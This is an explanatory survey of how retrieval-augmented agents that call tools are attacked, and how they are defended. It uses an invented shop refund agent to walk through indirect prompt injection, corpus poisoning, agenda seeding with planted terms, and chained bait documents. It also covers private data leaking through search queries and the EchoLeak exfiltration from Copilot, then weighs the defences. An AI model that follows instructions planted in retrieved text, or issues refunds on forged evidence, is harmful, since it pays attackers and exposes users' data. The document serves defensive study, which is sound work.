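# Security and Staleness Risks in Retrieval-Augmented Agents That Call Tools

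## How a retrieval-augmented agent turns text into tool calls

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and then acts by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software that runs at the model's request, such as a refund system, a database or an email service. The search supplies facts missing from the model's training data, such as a company's current policies. The tools let the model change something outside the conversation.

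*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced and named the first half of this design, joining a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. That system searched once and then answered, whereas an agent runs the same search inside a loop. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula et al., 2026), a survey of such agents, describes a model that chooses at each step whether to search, reason, use a tool or stop.

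A bad document does more damage when an agent can call tools. A person can still question a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may move money before anyone checks what it read. Someone may have written the document to redirect the agent, or the document may be out of date.

### An invented shop

In an invented example that later sections also use, a shop runs a support agent that searches its policy pages and past customer tickets. The agent's two tools are `get_order(order_id)`, which looks up an order, and `create_refund(order_id, amount, reason_code)`, which issues a refund.

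The shop has just lowered its refund limit, the most the agent may refund without asking staff, from $200 to $100. It has also renamed the reason code `DAMAGED` to `DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT`. The refund system rejects the old code but doesn't enforce the limit, which is stated only on the policy page.

### The index and similarity search

The agent searches an index, a stored copy of the policy pages that software has prepared for searching. To build the index, the software cuts each document into short passages and runs each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give similar embeddings to passages on similar subjects. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

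When a query *q* arrives, an encoder turns it into numbers too, and the software scores every passage *d* against it:

```
score(q, d) = embed(q) · embed(d)
```

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The retriever computes these scores and returns the *k* highest-scoring passages, where *k* is often five or ten. Some retrievers instead score passages by the words they share with the query, usually with a method called BM25.

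The formula has no term for who wrote a passage, when they wrote it, or whether it is true. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), attackers exploit the fact that retrieval systems optimise for relevance and not trustworthiness, so a malicious document will outrank legitimate ones if it is relevant enough.

An index also goes out of date. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Their system named the 2018 office-holder correctly 68% of the time with the 2018 index, but only 4% of the time with the 2016 index. Because every office tested had changed hands, the 4% reflects accuracy after a change, not how often changes happen. Replacing the index brought the system up to date without retraining, which is the main attraction of the design.

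### Query rewriting

People rarely type good search queries. For example, "Can I get my money back for it?" leaves out both the item and the problem. Most agents therefore include query rewriting, in which a model turns the user's words and the conversation so far into a new search query. In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) added this step before a web search because the user's text seldom matches the knowledge the task requires.

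The step can be very simple. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a competition entry, includes its team's prompt for GPT-4.1. The prompt instructs the model to write one standalone query based on the user's last message, use earlier messages only to resolve references and ambiguity, and add no new facts or assumptions.

In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested query rewriting on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that often switch topic. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the right passage in the results, averaged over all queries. On their scale, 100 would mean that the right passage always came first. The users' raw words scored 2.1. A model trained to write a single new query scored 34.3. The full system, which could rewrite up to five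 times and read the top five passages after each attempt, scored 41.4. The raw score is probably lower than it would be with a retriever based on embeddings, because the test used BM25, which gets very little from a query made of pronouns.

Most of the gain came from the first rewrite. The rest came from letting the model read passages before writing the next query, which also lets a document steer later searches.

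### Tool schemas and tool calls

The model learns what a tool accepts from a tool schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's parameters, their types and their permitted values. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, gives each tool a name, a description and a list of parameters in a standard format called JSON Schema. The shop's refund tool might look like this:

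```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Pay money back to the customer for one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"},
      "reason_code": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT", "WRONG_ITEM", "LATE"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason_code"],
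    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `enum` line lists the only reason codes that the schema permits.

A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. The model writes the request, and separate software executes it. In OpenAI's version, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, and the model returns a call. The application executes the call and sends back the result, and the model then answers or makes another call. Because ordinary software has the complete call before executing it, that software can refuse the call.

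OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which reliably makes calls fit the schema. This rules out a missing order number or a misspelt code, but it doesn't ensure that 150 dollars is the right amount.

### The loop, and one ordinary turn

Let *Q* be the user's question and *h* the history, meaning all the text given to the model as input. At the start of a turn, *h* contains the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the earlier messages and any notes the agent saved from previous sessions.

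```
1.  q ← rewrite(Q, h)        the model writes a search query
2.  D ← retrieve(q)          the retriever returns documents
3.  h ← h + D                the documents join the history
4.  the model searches again (back to 1),
    or calls a tool and gets result r:  h ← h + r, then repeats step 4,
    or answers and stops
```

Suppose a customer of the invented shop has already given the order number, 5512, and reported that a lamp arrived with a cracked shade. The customer now asks for the money back, and that request is *Q*. The model writes *q* = "refund policy item arrived damaged". The retriever returns the new policy page, with its limit of 100 dollars, and an old ticket about a broken vase. Both join *h*. The model calls `get_order("5512")`, and the result lists one lamp at 64 dollars. Since 64 is below the limit, the model writes:

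```
create_refund(order_id="5512", amount=64.00, reason_code="DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT")
```

The shop's software executes the call, the refund system returns a confirmation, and the model generates a message telling the customer that the money is on its way.

Everything went right here, but the call depended on four texts. The order number came from the customer, the amount from the order database, the reason code from the tool schema, and the permission to pay without asking anyone from the policy page. The finished call does not show where its contents or the permission came from, so it would have looked the same if the policy page had been forged or two months out of date.

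### Who writes the text, and how old it is

The plus sign in *h + D* means that a stranger's sentence goes into the same input as the shop's own rules. The table lists each kind of text that can enter the shop agent's context, who can write it and how old it may be.

| Text | Who can write it | How old it may be |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers | As old as the last deployment |
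| User message | The customer, or a stranger whose text the customer pastes in | Seconds, though pasted text may be older |
| Policy page | Staff with editing rights, or an intruder who obtains them | As old as the indexed copy; years, if nobody removes old pages |
| Customer ticket | Any customer, and the staff who reply | Minutes to years |
| Web page | Anyone | Often unknown |
| Tool description | The tool's developer, who may work for another company | As old as the agent's last download of the tool list |
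| Tool result | The tool's software, and whoever filled in the fields that it returns | Current on arrival, unless the tool returns a saved copy; it ages as the conversation goes on |
| Stored memory | The agent, drawing on any text above | As old as the session that produced it, with no expiry unless the developers set one |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets and code repositories among the content that an outside attacker may control. Tickets are the shop's obvious weak point, because any customer can write one and the agent searches them together with the official policies.

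The last three rows are easier to overlook. A tool result from the shop's own database may include a delivery note that a customer typed. Tool descriptions can also change. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to outside tools, allows a server to change its set of tools over time. It also requires client software to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. With stored memory, the agent may save text from a bad document and read it again in every later session.

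### Hostile text

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* for text placed in a document or tool result so that the model follows it as an instruction. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation can leave the text where a search is likely to find it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built. The planted text could control whether and how an application called other software.

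In the shop, an attacker could open a ticket about a damaged parcel and add a line telling the support agent to refund 100 dollars to the attacker's order. The agent would later retrieve that ticket when another customer asks about damage.

Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents so that they are retrieved and mislead the agent. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions for a poisoned text. It must score high enough for the retriever to return it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. They built each text from two parts, one for each condition. With five poisoned texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million passages, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

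A poisoned document can work without any instructions, through false information alone, such as a forged policy page that states a limit of 500 dollars. *RAGuard* (2026), a proposed defence, covers only this factual kind of poisoning, not embedded instructions. An attacker can combine the two by putting both false information and injected instructions in the same document.

The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Zou and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it produced a particular wrong answer. For an agent, success usually means a particular tool call, such as one that refunds the attacker's order.

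These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that five poisoned texts can fill all five places in the search results, leaving the model no clean passage to compare them with. Korn planted one document per question, set the basic search to return ten passages, and counted only questions that a system had answered correctly before the attack. All the systems used GPT-5-mini. The attack succeeded 81.9% of the time against a system that searches once and answers, and 24.4% against a recursive language model, which writes code to inspect parts of a large body of text. A success rate therefore depends on the whole system and the particular attack, not only on the model.

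### Stale text

Stale text was once accurate but no longer is. It can lead an agent to act on a superseded fact, one that a newer statement has replaced, without anyone intending harm. For example, the shop's old policy page may still be in the index beside the new one, as often happens. If the retriever returns the old page, the agent may refund 150 dollars for a damaged chair, and the refund system will accept the call because it doesn't check the limit. If the agent still has a tool description from before the renaming, it will send `DAMAGED`, and the refund system will reject the call, which is inconvenient but alerts someone to the problem.

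Hostile text and stale text both cause harm when a tool call relies on text that nobody has properly checked. If the text sets a refund limit, for example, the missing check may be whether the writer had the authority to set it or whether it still applied.

Attackers adapt to a safeguard, while staleness does not. The shop can compare a sample of last month's refunds with the rules in force on the day of each refund, and the resulting error rate should hold until something about the shop changes. A check that catches 90% of stale pages should therefore remove roughly 90% of the errors they cause. A filter that catches 90% of hostile tickets gives much less protection, because an attacker can reword a ticket until one version gets through and then send only tickets of that kind.

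Security and staleness risks also interact, which complicates the defences against both. The attack in Korn's tests contradicted the true answer, described that answer's sources as outdated, and presented the false answer as the latest data. Korn compared it with a passage that only contradicted the true answer, which stood in for ordinary errors such as outdated documents and conflicting policy versions. In three of the four systems, most of the attack's advantage over the plain passage came from framing the false answer as newer, not from ranking higher in the search results. An agent that trusts whichever page is labelled the newest may handle honest updates well but still be easily fooled by a forged one.

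## How retrieved text steers the agent's search queries

An agent uses what it has read to decide what to search for next, so anyone who wrote part of that text has some influence over the next search. A planted document can therefore affect the agent well before it issues any refund.

An attacker's document can steer the agent's searches by including an instruction that the query-writing model follows. It can also do this without an instruction, by mentioning an unfamiliar term that appears only on the attacker's other pages, which the agent finds when it looks the term up. Separately, even when no attacker's text is present, the agent may copy private information from its context into a query that it sends to an outside search service.

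Repeated searches can weaken or strengthen an attack. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, point out that repeated searches dilute the effect of a single poisoned document, because the agent goes on to find others that contradict it. They also amplify the effect of a document that changes the agent's plan. Mishra and colleagues add that the agent may pick up injected text in every extra round.

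### Instructions that reach the query-writing model

A query-rewriting model uses the earlier conversation as well as the customer's latest message. The prompt in *Contextualizing Search Queries In-Context Learning for Conversational Rewriting with LLMs* (2025) instructs the model to consult that history. In *AdaRewriter* (2025), another rewriting method, the model's input includes every earlier question and the system's answer to each.

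An attacker can use those answers to influence later search queries. If the shop's agent quoted a customer ticket two turns ago, the quoted words are now part of the conversation, so the rewriting model reads them even though no software passed it the ticket. An instruction hidden in those words could make the model add a phrase to the next query that moves the attacker's other tickets to the top of the results. The main model would then read those tickets as ordinary search results. Customers rarely see the queries, so they would be unlikely to notice.

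There is little evidence on how often a separate query-rewriting model follows a retrieved document's instructions to change a query. Most tests of poisoned documents use a whole agent in which one model reads, reasons and writes the queries, so they can't show whether a failure came from the rewriting step. The nearest direct test is *PIDP-Attack* (2026), in which an attacker appends a fixed text to the user's query without needing to know what the user will ask. The text contains a question for which the attacker has already planted passages, and it shifts the query's embedding towards those passages. A few added words can therefore redirect a search, but in this attack the attacker adds them directly instead of getting a rewriting model to do it.

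### Terms that lead to the attacker's other pages

It is sensible for an agent to look up an unfamiliar term, so it is hard to defend against an attacker who plants one. Suppose a customer has bought a 150-dollar chair from the invented shop and plans to claim that it arrived damaged. Any refund above 100 dollars is supposed to need staff approval. Weeks earlier, the customer opened several support tickets that mention a "carrier guarantee", which doesn't exist.

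1. The customer asks for a refund, and the agent searches for "refund policy item arrived damaged". The retriever returns the current policy page, with its limit of 100 dollars, and one of the planted tickets, which mentions the carrier guarantee in passing.
2. The policy page has nothing on a guarantee, so the model searches for "carrier guarantee damaged furniture". No genuine page uses the phrase. The customer's other tickets do, and they come first in the results.
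3. These tickets describe the guarantee as covering the full price of furniture without staff approval. The agent now has several documents that agree with one another, and a policy page that never mentions the guarantee and so doesn't deny it.
4. The agent calls `get_order`, which returns a price of 150 dollars, and then calls `create_refund` for that amount. The refund system accepts the call because it doesn't enforce the limit.

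None of the tickets contained instructions for the agent, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing. The search log does contain signs of the attack. "Carrier guarantee" first appears in the agent's second query, no official page contains the phrase, and every document that explains it came from one customer's account.

Luo and colleagues tested this pattern, which they call agenda seeding, on agents that research products and recommend one. They invented five products in each of 20 real categories, such as portable power stations, and generated 18 ordinary web pages per category, made up of reviews, forum threads and buying guides. One product in each category was clearly the best. The attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-best and could add three pages. One was a buying guide that agreed with the mainstream reviews, never mentioned the attacker's product, and introduced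 a made-up performance measure that it claimed other reviewers had overlooked. The other two covered that measure and reported that the attacker's product scored highest on it.

The agent searched in three rounds, writing new queries after each round of reading. Luo and colleagues ran it 3,520 times in total, using three models: Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. Without an attack, it always recommended the best product. With agenda seeding, it recommended the attacker's product in 16% of runs, and in 28% when the category had only six ordinary pages instead of 18.

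More direct attacks that also used three pages did much worse. Pages that praised the attacker's product as the best overall succeeded in 0% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 6% with six. When Luo and colleagues added a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend the product, the rates were 5% and 1%, respectively. The agent read and cited these pages in nearly every run, but it followed the larger number of reviews that disagreed. Honest reviewers had never heard of the made-up measure, so no review contradicted it.

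The agent searched for the made-up measure in 72% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 88% with six. Steering its searches was not essential, because in 82% of runs with six ordinary pages, the agent found the attacker's pages about the measure in the first round, before it had read anything that could influence a query. Agenda seeding therefore works partly by changing what the agent searches for and partly by adding a new standard of comparison to the evidence.

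The models also differed more than the averages suggest. With six ordinary pages, Qwen recommended the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the made-up measure in every report but seldom ranked products by it. The test used a tiny web and a search that ranked pages by the words they shared with the query, so Luo and colleagues present the rates as evidence that the attack can work, not as estimates for commercial products.

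### Chains of planted documents

An attacker can also plant documents that explicitly recommend the agent's next search. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds. A bait document matches one of the agent's early searches and suggests a follow-up search for an obscure phrase. Chain-link documents contain that phrase and suggest further searches. The last document supplies the attacker's answer and an instruction to give it. Because no genuine document contains the obscure phrases, none compete with the planted ones after the first step.

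This attack mixes planted terms with instructions. In one run that Choi and colleagues reproduce, the model read the bait and then reasoned that it needed to follow the instructions to search. So models that write search queries do sometimes obey instructions in retrieved documents, although in this agent the same model also did everything else.

Choi and colleagues tried the attack on two agent frameworks, ReAct and WebThinker, with two open models each. The models (Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones. On three sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the attacker's answer appeared in 23% to 78% of responses. Older attacks did worse in every setting. The best of them reached 46% in the main comparison, and only against one model. PoisonedRAG, which had a 97% success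 rate against a system that searches once, never got above 10% in these tests.

The attack's success depended more on the order in which the agent found the documents than on their content. When Choi and colleagues merged the three kinds of document into one, so that the agent read the same material all at once, the attacker's success rate on the HotpotQA questions fell from 39% to 12% with Qwen and from 51% to 6% with QwQ. Leading an agent away from its question can also prevent a correct answer even when the attacker fails to supply another. When they removed only the last document, the attacker's success rate fell to zero, but Qwen still answered only 24% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% without an attack.

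Choi and colleagues gave the attacker considerable advantages in these tests. They assumed that the attacker had watched the agent's searches on the target question, which some commercial research agents display as they work, and had planted five documents for each search. When the attacker couldn't see the searches, success against WebThinker ranged from 23% to 38%, compared with 23% to 57% when it could. Hiding the agent's searches from the public helps somewhat, but it also makes the agent's work harder for honest users to check.

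### Bad plans and bad evidence

Planted documents could harm an answer by giving the agent false evidence or by changing the questions it investigates. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects in agents that divide a research question into subtasks, search for each one and write a report. In one example, the question is about the state of commercial nuclear fusion, and the planted documents argue that sonofusion, a fringe approach, has overtaken the mainstream one. The agent then creates a subtask on sonofusion, and its searches for that subtask return more of the planted documents.

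Pan and colleagues measured the damage as the share of claims in the final report that matched claims in the planted documents. They gave more weight to claims about causes and claims that frame the whole topic. The score therefore measures how much of a report the attacker influenced, not the attack success rate. With five planted documents, it averaged 26.4% over 25 questions.

They then saved the lists of subtasks from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, and reran the searches with each list fixed.

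| Subtask list taken from a run with | One planted document during the searches | Five planted documents during the searches |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

When the agent worked from the less affected list of subtasks, adding four more planted documents made no difference, since few of its searches were on subjects those documents covered. Changing the list raised the score by more than half, even with only one planted document available. For this kind of agent, protecting the plan seems to matter more than removing every bad document. The tests used older OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini) and a simulated web ranking, which Pan and colleagues expect to overstate the danger on the real web.

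*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker can also influence an agent's later searches by supplying a compromised retriever model, without altering any document.

### Private information in outgoing queries

The shop's agent searches only the shop's own index. If the shop added web search so the agent could look up a delivery company's claims rules, a query might include the customer's name, the order number and a description of the damage. The search provider and anyone else able to read the traffic would see all of it.

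A series of queries can reveal more than any single one. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional company, Lee's Market, whose internal documents record that its online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. An agent searches the web twice for the company's traffic growth, finds the figure in the internal documents, and then searches the web for something else that involves 15%. Someone who sees all three queries can guess that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

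The benchmark has 1,001 tasks. Most alternate between a company's internal documents and the public web, and each answer is needed for the next question. A second model acts as the observer, which sees only the web queries and tries to work out private facts about the company. A run counts as a leak if the observer gets at least one such fact fully or partly right.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked in 34.0% of runs even though no attacker had planted anything. When Gurung and colleagues trained it only to solve more tasks, its success rate rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but its leakage rate also rose, to 51.8%. The trained model sent about twice as many web queries. Developers who measure only an agent's search performance as they improve it could easily increase leakage without knowing.

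Training that also penalised leaking queries reduced leakage to 6.5%, with a success rate of 58.1%. Even though the trained model sent more web queries than the untrained version, the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. With a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, as observer and judge, leakage on 100 test tasks fell from 52.0% to 14.3%. The improvement is large under both observers, but the remaining risk depends on how capable the observer is. Both observers saw every query in order, which is more than many real eavesdroppers would see.

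Attackers can deliberately cause leaks by planting text for the agent to retrieve. Luo and colleagues' survey describes an earlier attack in which hidden instructions on a website caused an agent to look up sensitive company data and send it to the attacker's server. An agent that can read private documents and send web requests is exposed to this kind of attack even if it has no other tools.

### Whether rewording the question keeps poisoned documents out

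Attackers usually write a poisoned document to match a particular question. The tests provide little evidence that query rewriting protects the agent, even though it changes the question's wording.

In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted pairs of documents that imply a false answer only when read together. In their example, one document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other states that the team that won those Games also won the 2018 World Cup. Neither contains the false claim that Argentina won the World Cup. When two such documents were among ten retrieved passages, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the attacker's answer to between 83% and 90% of questions, depending on the dataset.

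To test rewriting, Zhang and colleagues wrote the planted documents for the original questions, then searched with five reworded versions of each question. The retriever returned both planted documents 99.9% of the time. This makes sense because a good rewrite keeps the question's meaning and so has much the same embedding. The test did not measure how often the model then gave the false answer.

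In tests that measured the final output, rewording the query left much of the attack's effect intact. In *CamoDocs* (2026), the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded 66.1% of the time after the defender rephrased the query. Pan and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered their contamination score from 38.5% to 24.6% on a subset of ten questions. The main reason to rewrite queries is to improve search results, and any protection is an added benefit.

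### Limiting what the query writer can read

A shop could run the model that rewrites search queries in a separate call, with no tools and only the customer's own messages as input. Instructions in a retrieved ticket would then never reach that model. If a customer pasted in hostile text, the model could only write a bad query, though that query might still return planted documents.

A rewriting model that sees only the customer's messages can't resolve references to the agent's replies. If the agent has listed two orders and the customer answers "the second one", the model can't tell which order that is. Software could supply the order number from the database without including the agent's full reply. Direct tests of withholding the agent's replies are scarce, as are tests of the attack this safeguard addresses, so the main argument for it is that a model can't follow an instruction it never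 receives.

This safeguard also can't cover every search, because many questions require a term that the agent can get only from a document. For example, a customer may ask whether the manufacturer of a lamp will replace its shade, and the agent must find the manufacturer's name before it can search for the warranty. Letting the model read passages between rewrites also improved search results in tests by Coelho and colleagues. A developer can isolate the first query with little loss, but isolating every query would give up that improvement and leave multi-step questions unanswered.

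### Keeping later queries close to the original question

When later queries must draw on retrieved documents, the developer can try to keep those queries relevant to the user's question. Pan and colleagues repeat the original question in the prompt whenever the agent creates new subtasks or follow-up questions. On their ten-question subset, this lowered contamination from 38.5% to 18.3%, the best result of the four defences they compared. It also raised the report quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because the reports stayed on topic. The method adds only a few words to each prompt, but it leaves the planted documents in the search results. Pan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could write documents that stay close to the original question.

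Luo and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which software compares the embedding of each new query with that of the original question and discards the query if the two differ too much. They set the cut-off to keep 90% of follow-up queries when there was no attack. The software discarded only 39% of the queries that mentioned the made-up measure, and the attacker's product won just as often as before.

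A query's similarity to the customer's question is a poor guide to whether the query is legitimate. In the shop example, the illegitimate query "carrier guarantee damaged furniture" is very close to a question about a refund for a damaged chair, while a legitimate search for a lamp manufacturer's name is further from the customer's question. A similarity cut-off strict enough to block the first query would probably block the second as well.

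Luo and colleagues compared this cut-off with three other defences against agenda seeding. The table gives their results for Qwen and DeepSeek combined, and each percentage is based on 160 runs.

| Defence | Attacker's product recommended under attack | Best product recommended under attack | Best product recommended without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Detecting and discarding pages with instructions to an AI | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
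| Discarding queries unlike the original question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Telling the agent to cross-check sources and distrust poorly supported measures | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Labelling pages found through a term that only one site had mentioned | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

The instruction detector caught every page that contained a command to an AI and blocked no ordinary pages. It failed against agenda seeding because the pages used in that attack contain no commands. It also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by about 69% per run. The next section covers filters that check document text for other signs of attack.

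Telling the agent to cross-check its sources reduced the attacker's success rate the most. With Kimi-K3, the rate fell from 30% to zero. But much of the reduction came from agents declining to recommend anything, which they did in 22.5% of runs under attack and 12.5% of runs without one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the agent declines. For example, a shop that passes undecided refunds to its staff can tolerate many more refusals than one that promises instant decisions.

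The last row of the table is Luo and colleagues' own proposal. When a new query depends on a name or acronym that only one site has mentioned so far, the software labels the pages found through that query, and the agent must not base its conclusion on them alone. This did no measurable harm when there was no attack. However, it applied in only 21% of attacked runs, and when the attacker mentioned the term on a second site, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%. The shop could make a similar rule harder to evade by counting customer accounts as well as documents, and by requiring an official page before a new term can affect a refund. A later section covers an extension of this idea, in which labels stay attached to a value until it reaches a tool call.

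### Restricting sources and search rounds

Restricting where the agent searches can prevent a class of attacks. If the shop's agent could look up refund rules only in the policy pages, a search for the carrier guarantee would find nothing to support it. The shop could keep tickets in a separate index for other questions, such as how staff fixed a loose lamp fitting. The agent would miss any genuine refund rule that staff had explained in a ticket but never added to the policy pages, so someone would have to keep those pages complete.

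Approving sources by name is less reliable on the open web. Luo and colleagues' survey describes an attack called WARP that changes about 13 words on a forum or question-and-answer page that research agents already retrieve often. In simulations with three open-source agents, the altered page appeared in 57% to 76% of runs, and the final report cited it in 38% to 51%. A list of approved sites doesn't help if outsiders can edit those sites, and excluding all user-written pages would remove much of the practical experience people look for online.

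Each planted document also has more influence in a small collection. Pan and colleagues found that two or three documents planted in the agent's own store did a lot of damage, but attackers needed more when the documents had to compete with web pages. Luo and colleagues' attack likewise worked better when there were fewer ordinary pages. A shop that relies on a short list of policy pages should therefore carefully control who can edit them.

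Capping the number of search rounds is simple and limits the bill if planted text sends the agent on endless searches, but the evidence that it prevents steering is modest. When Luo and colleagues allowed only one round, with 18 ordinary pages per category, the attacker's success fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with so few runs. Pan and colleagues varied the depth of research and found that contamination stayed between 13% and 16% with three planted documents. In deeper runs, the planted claims appeared less as an obvious slant and more as plain statements of fact, which readers may find harder to spot.

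Choi and colleagues' results also suggest that a cap on searches would have to be very low. Even without chain-link documents, their attack succeeded on 51% of HotpotQA questions with Llama, though on only 3% with DeepSeek. The shop might reasonably allow two or three searches for a refund and then pass the conversation to staff. A cap that low would stop an agent from doing open-ended research.

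### Filtering and logging outgoing queries

Queries that leave the company need their own check, which ordinary software can run after the model writes the query and before it is sent. Gurung and colleagues tried a filter that removes the names of people, organisations and places, and similar identifying terms, from each web query. Combined with their privacy training, it reduced leakage to 1.1% of runs. The filter lowered the trained model's success rate from 58.1% to 52.6%, because some searches don't work without the name. Removing only the names that the agent had seen in internal documents also reduced leakage.

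Asking the model to be careful was less dependable. A prompt that warned about leaks reduced leakage from 34.0% to 25.5% in the untrained Qwen model. It helped Gemma4-31B a great deal but StepFun-3.5-Flash hardly at all. Where it helped, it seems to have worked mainly because the models searched the web less often.

An agent's web traffic can reveal its prompts even if its search queries are filtered. Luo and colleagues' survey cites work in which an observer inferred a research agent's hidden prompts from the sequence of websites it visited and the size and timing of its traffic, without reading any queries. An agent that handles very sensitive material may need a private copy of the sources it searches, which costs money to maintain and gradually goes out of date.

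A log of the agent's queries lets the shop find an attack afterwards, though it won't stop one as it happens. Each entry should record the query, the user's original question, the documents the model had read by then, and the documents the search returned. Staff can then trace a phrase such as "carrier guarantee" back to the ticket that introduced it and look for other refunds that depended on it. The log will contain customers' private details, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

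The shop can also use the log to test its own agent before launch. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) showed models an invented concept and counted the runs in which the model's first query mentioned it. Staff could put a harmless made-up term in a ticket in a test copy of the index and count the queries that contain it. Because the study allowed only one search per run, its counts leave out models that would have looked the concept up later. A shop should let its test conversations run to the end and count both the searches for the term and the refunds that relied on it.

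## Screening untrusted text before the model acts on it

Even if an agent's searches stay on topic, they can return a hostile ticket that matches the customer's question. The next defence is input sanitisation, which means removing, marking or blocking suspect text before the model acts on it. A developer can do this when documents enter the index, when the retriever returns them, and when software assembles the model's input. The company that trains the model can also teach it to give less weight to instructions in documents.

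These safeguards work best against text that contains instructions. They have little to detect in a document that misleads without giving instructions, like the tickets about the carrier guarantee.

### Attacks on deployed products

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their emails and files. An attacker could email the employee text containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with confidential material, follow the instructions, and put some of that material into a web address. The employee's browser would load the address automatically, sending the material to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

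Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch such emails, but Aim Labs got one past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited it.

By 2026, criminals were planting prompt injections in emails and websites. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Zscaler, another security company, found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Criminals are also developing tools for these attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Finding an injection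 doesn't show how often agents obey it, so the best evidence on that comes from controlled tests.

### Cleaning documents before they enter the index

The simplest safeguard is to control who can add documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists access control among the main input-side defences. The shop could require a second member of staff to approve every change to a policy page. It can't do the same for tickets, because customers have to be able to write them. This is another reason to keep tickets out of searches for refund rules. An email assistant could similarly leave out messages from strangers when it searches for confidential material, since EchoLeak depended on a search that returned both.

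Staff also need a way to remove a hostile document once they find it. Deleting a ticket from the support system may leave a copy in the index, where the agent can still retrieve it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

The next safeguard is to keep only the text that a human reader would see. Web pages and emails can contain white letters on a white background, comments in the page's code, and characters that have no visible form. A program that extracts all the text from a file will pass these on to the model. The shop's indexing software could clean each document as follows:

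```
1.  render the page or email as a reader would see it
2.  keep only the text that appears on the screen
3.  delete invisible characters, except where a script needs them
4.  index the cleaned text
5.  store the original where the model cannot read it
```

The exception in step 3 is necessary because Persian and several Indian scripts use some invisible characters to control how letters join, and some emoji depend on them too. Step 2 also removes the written descriptions of images that blind readers rely on, which may be the only text on the page that explains a diagram. A developer who needs those descriptions could keep them but label them as text that most readers never see. Step 5 gives staff a copy to examine if they later suspect an attack.

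Cleaning takes little computation, since the software processes each document only once, and it removes the kind of hidden text that Barracuda and Zscaler found. It doesn't remove visible instructions, such as a ticket that asks the support agent to refund 100 dollars to the attacker's order. A member of staff would probably find that ticket suspicious, but nobody reads every ticket before the agent does.

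### Running a classifier on retrieved passages

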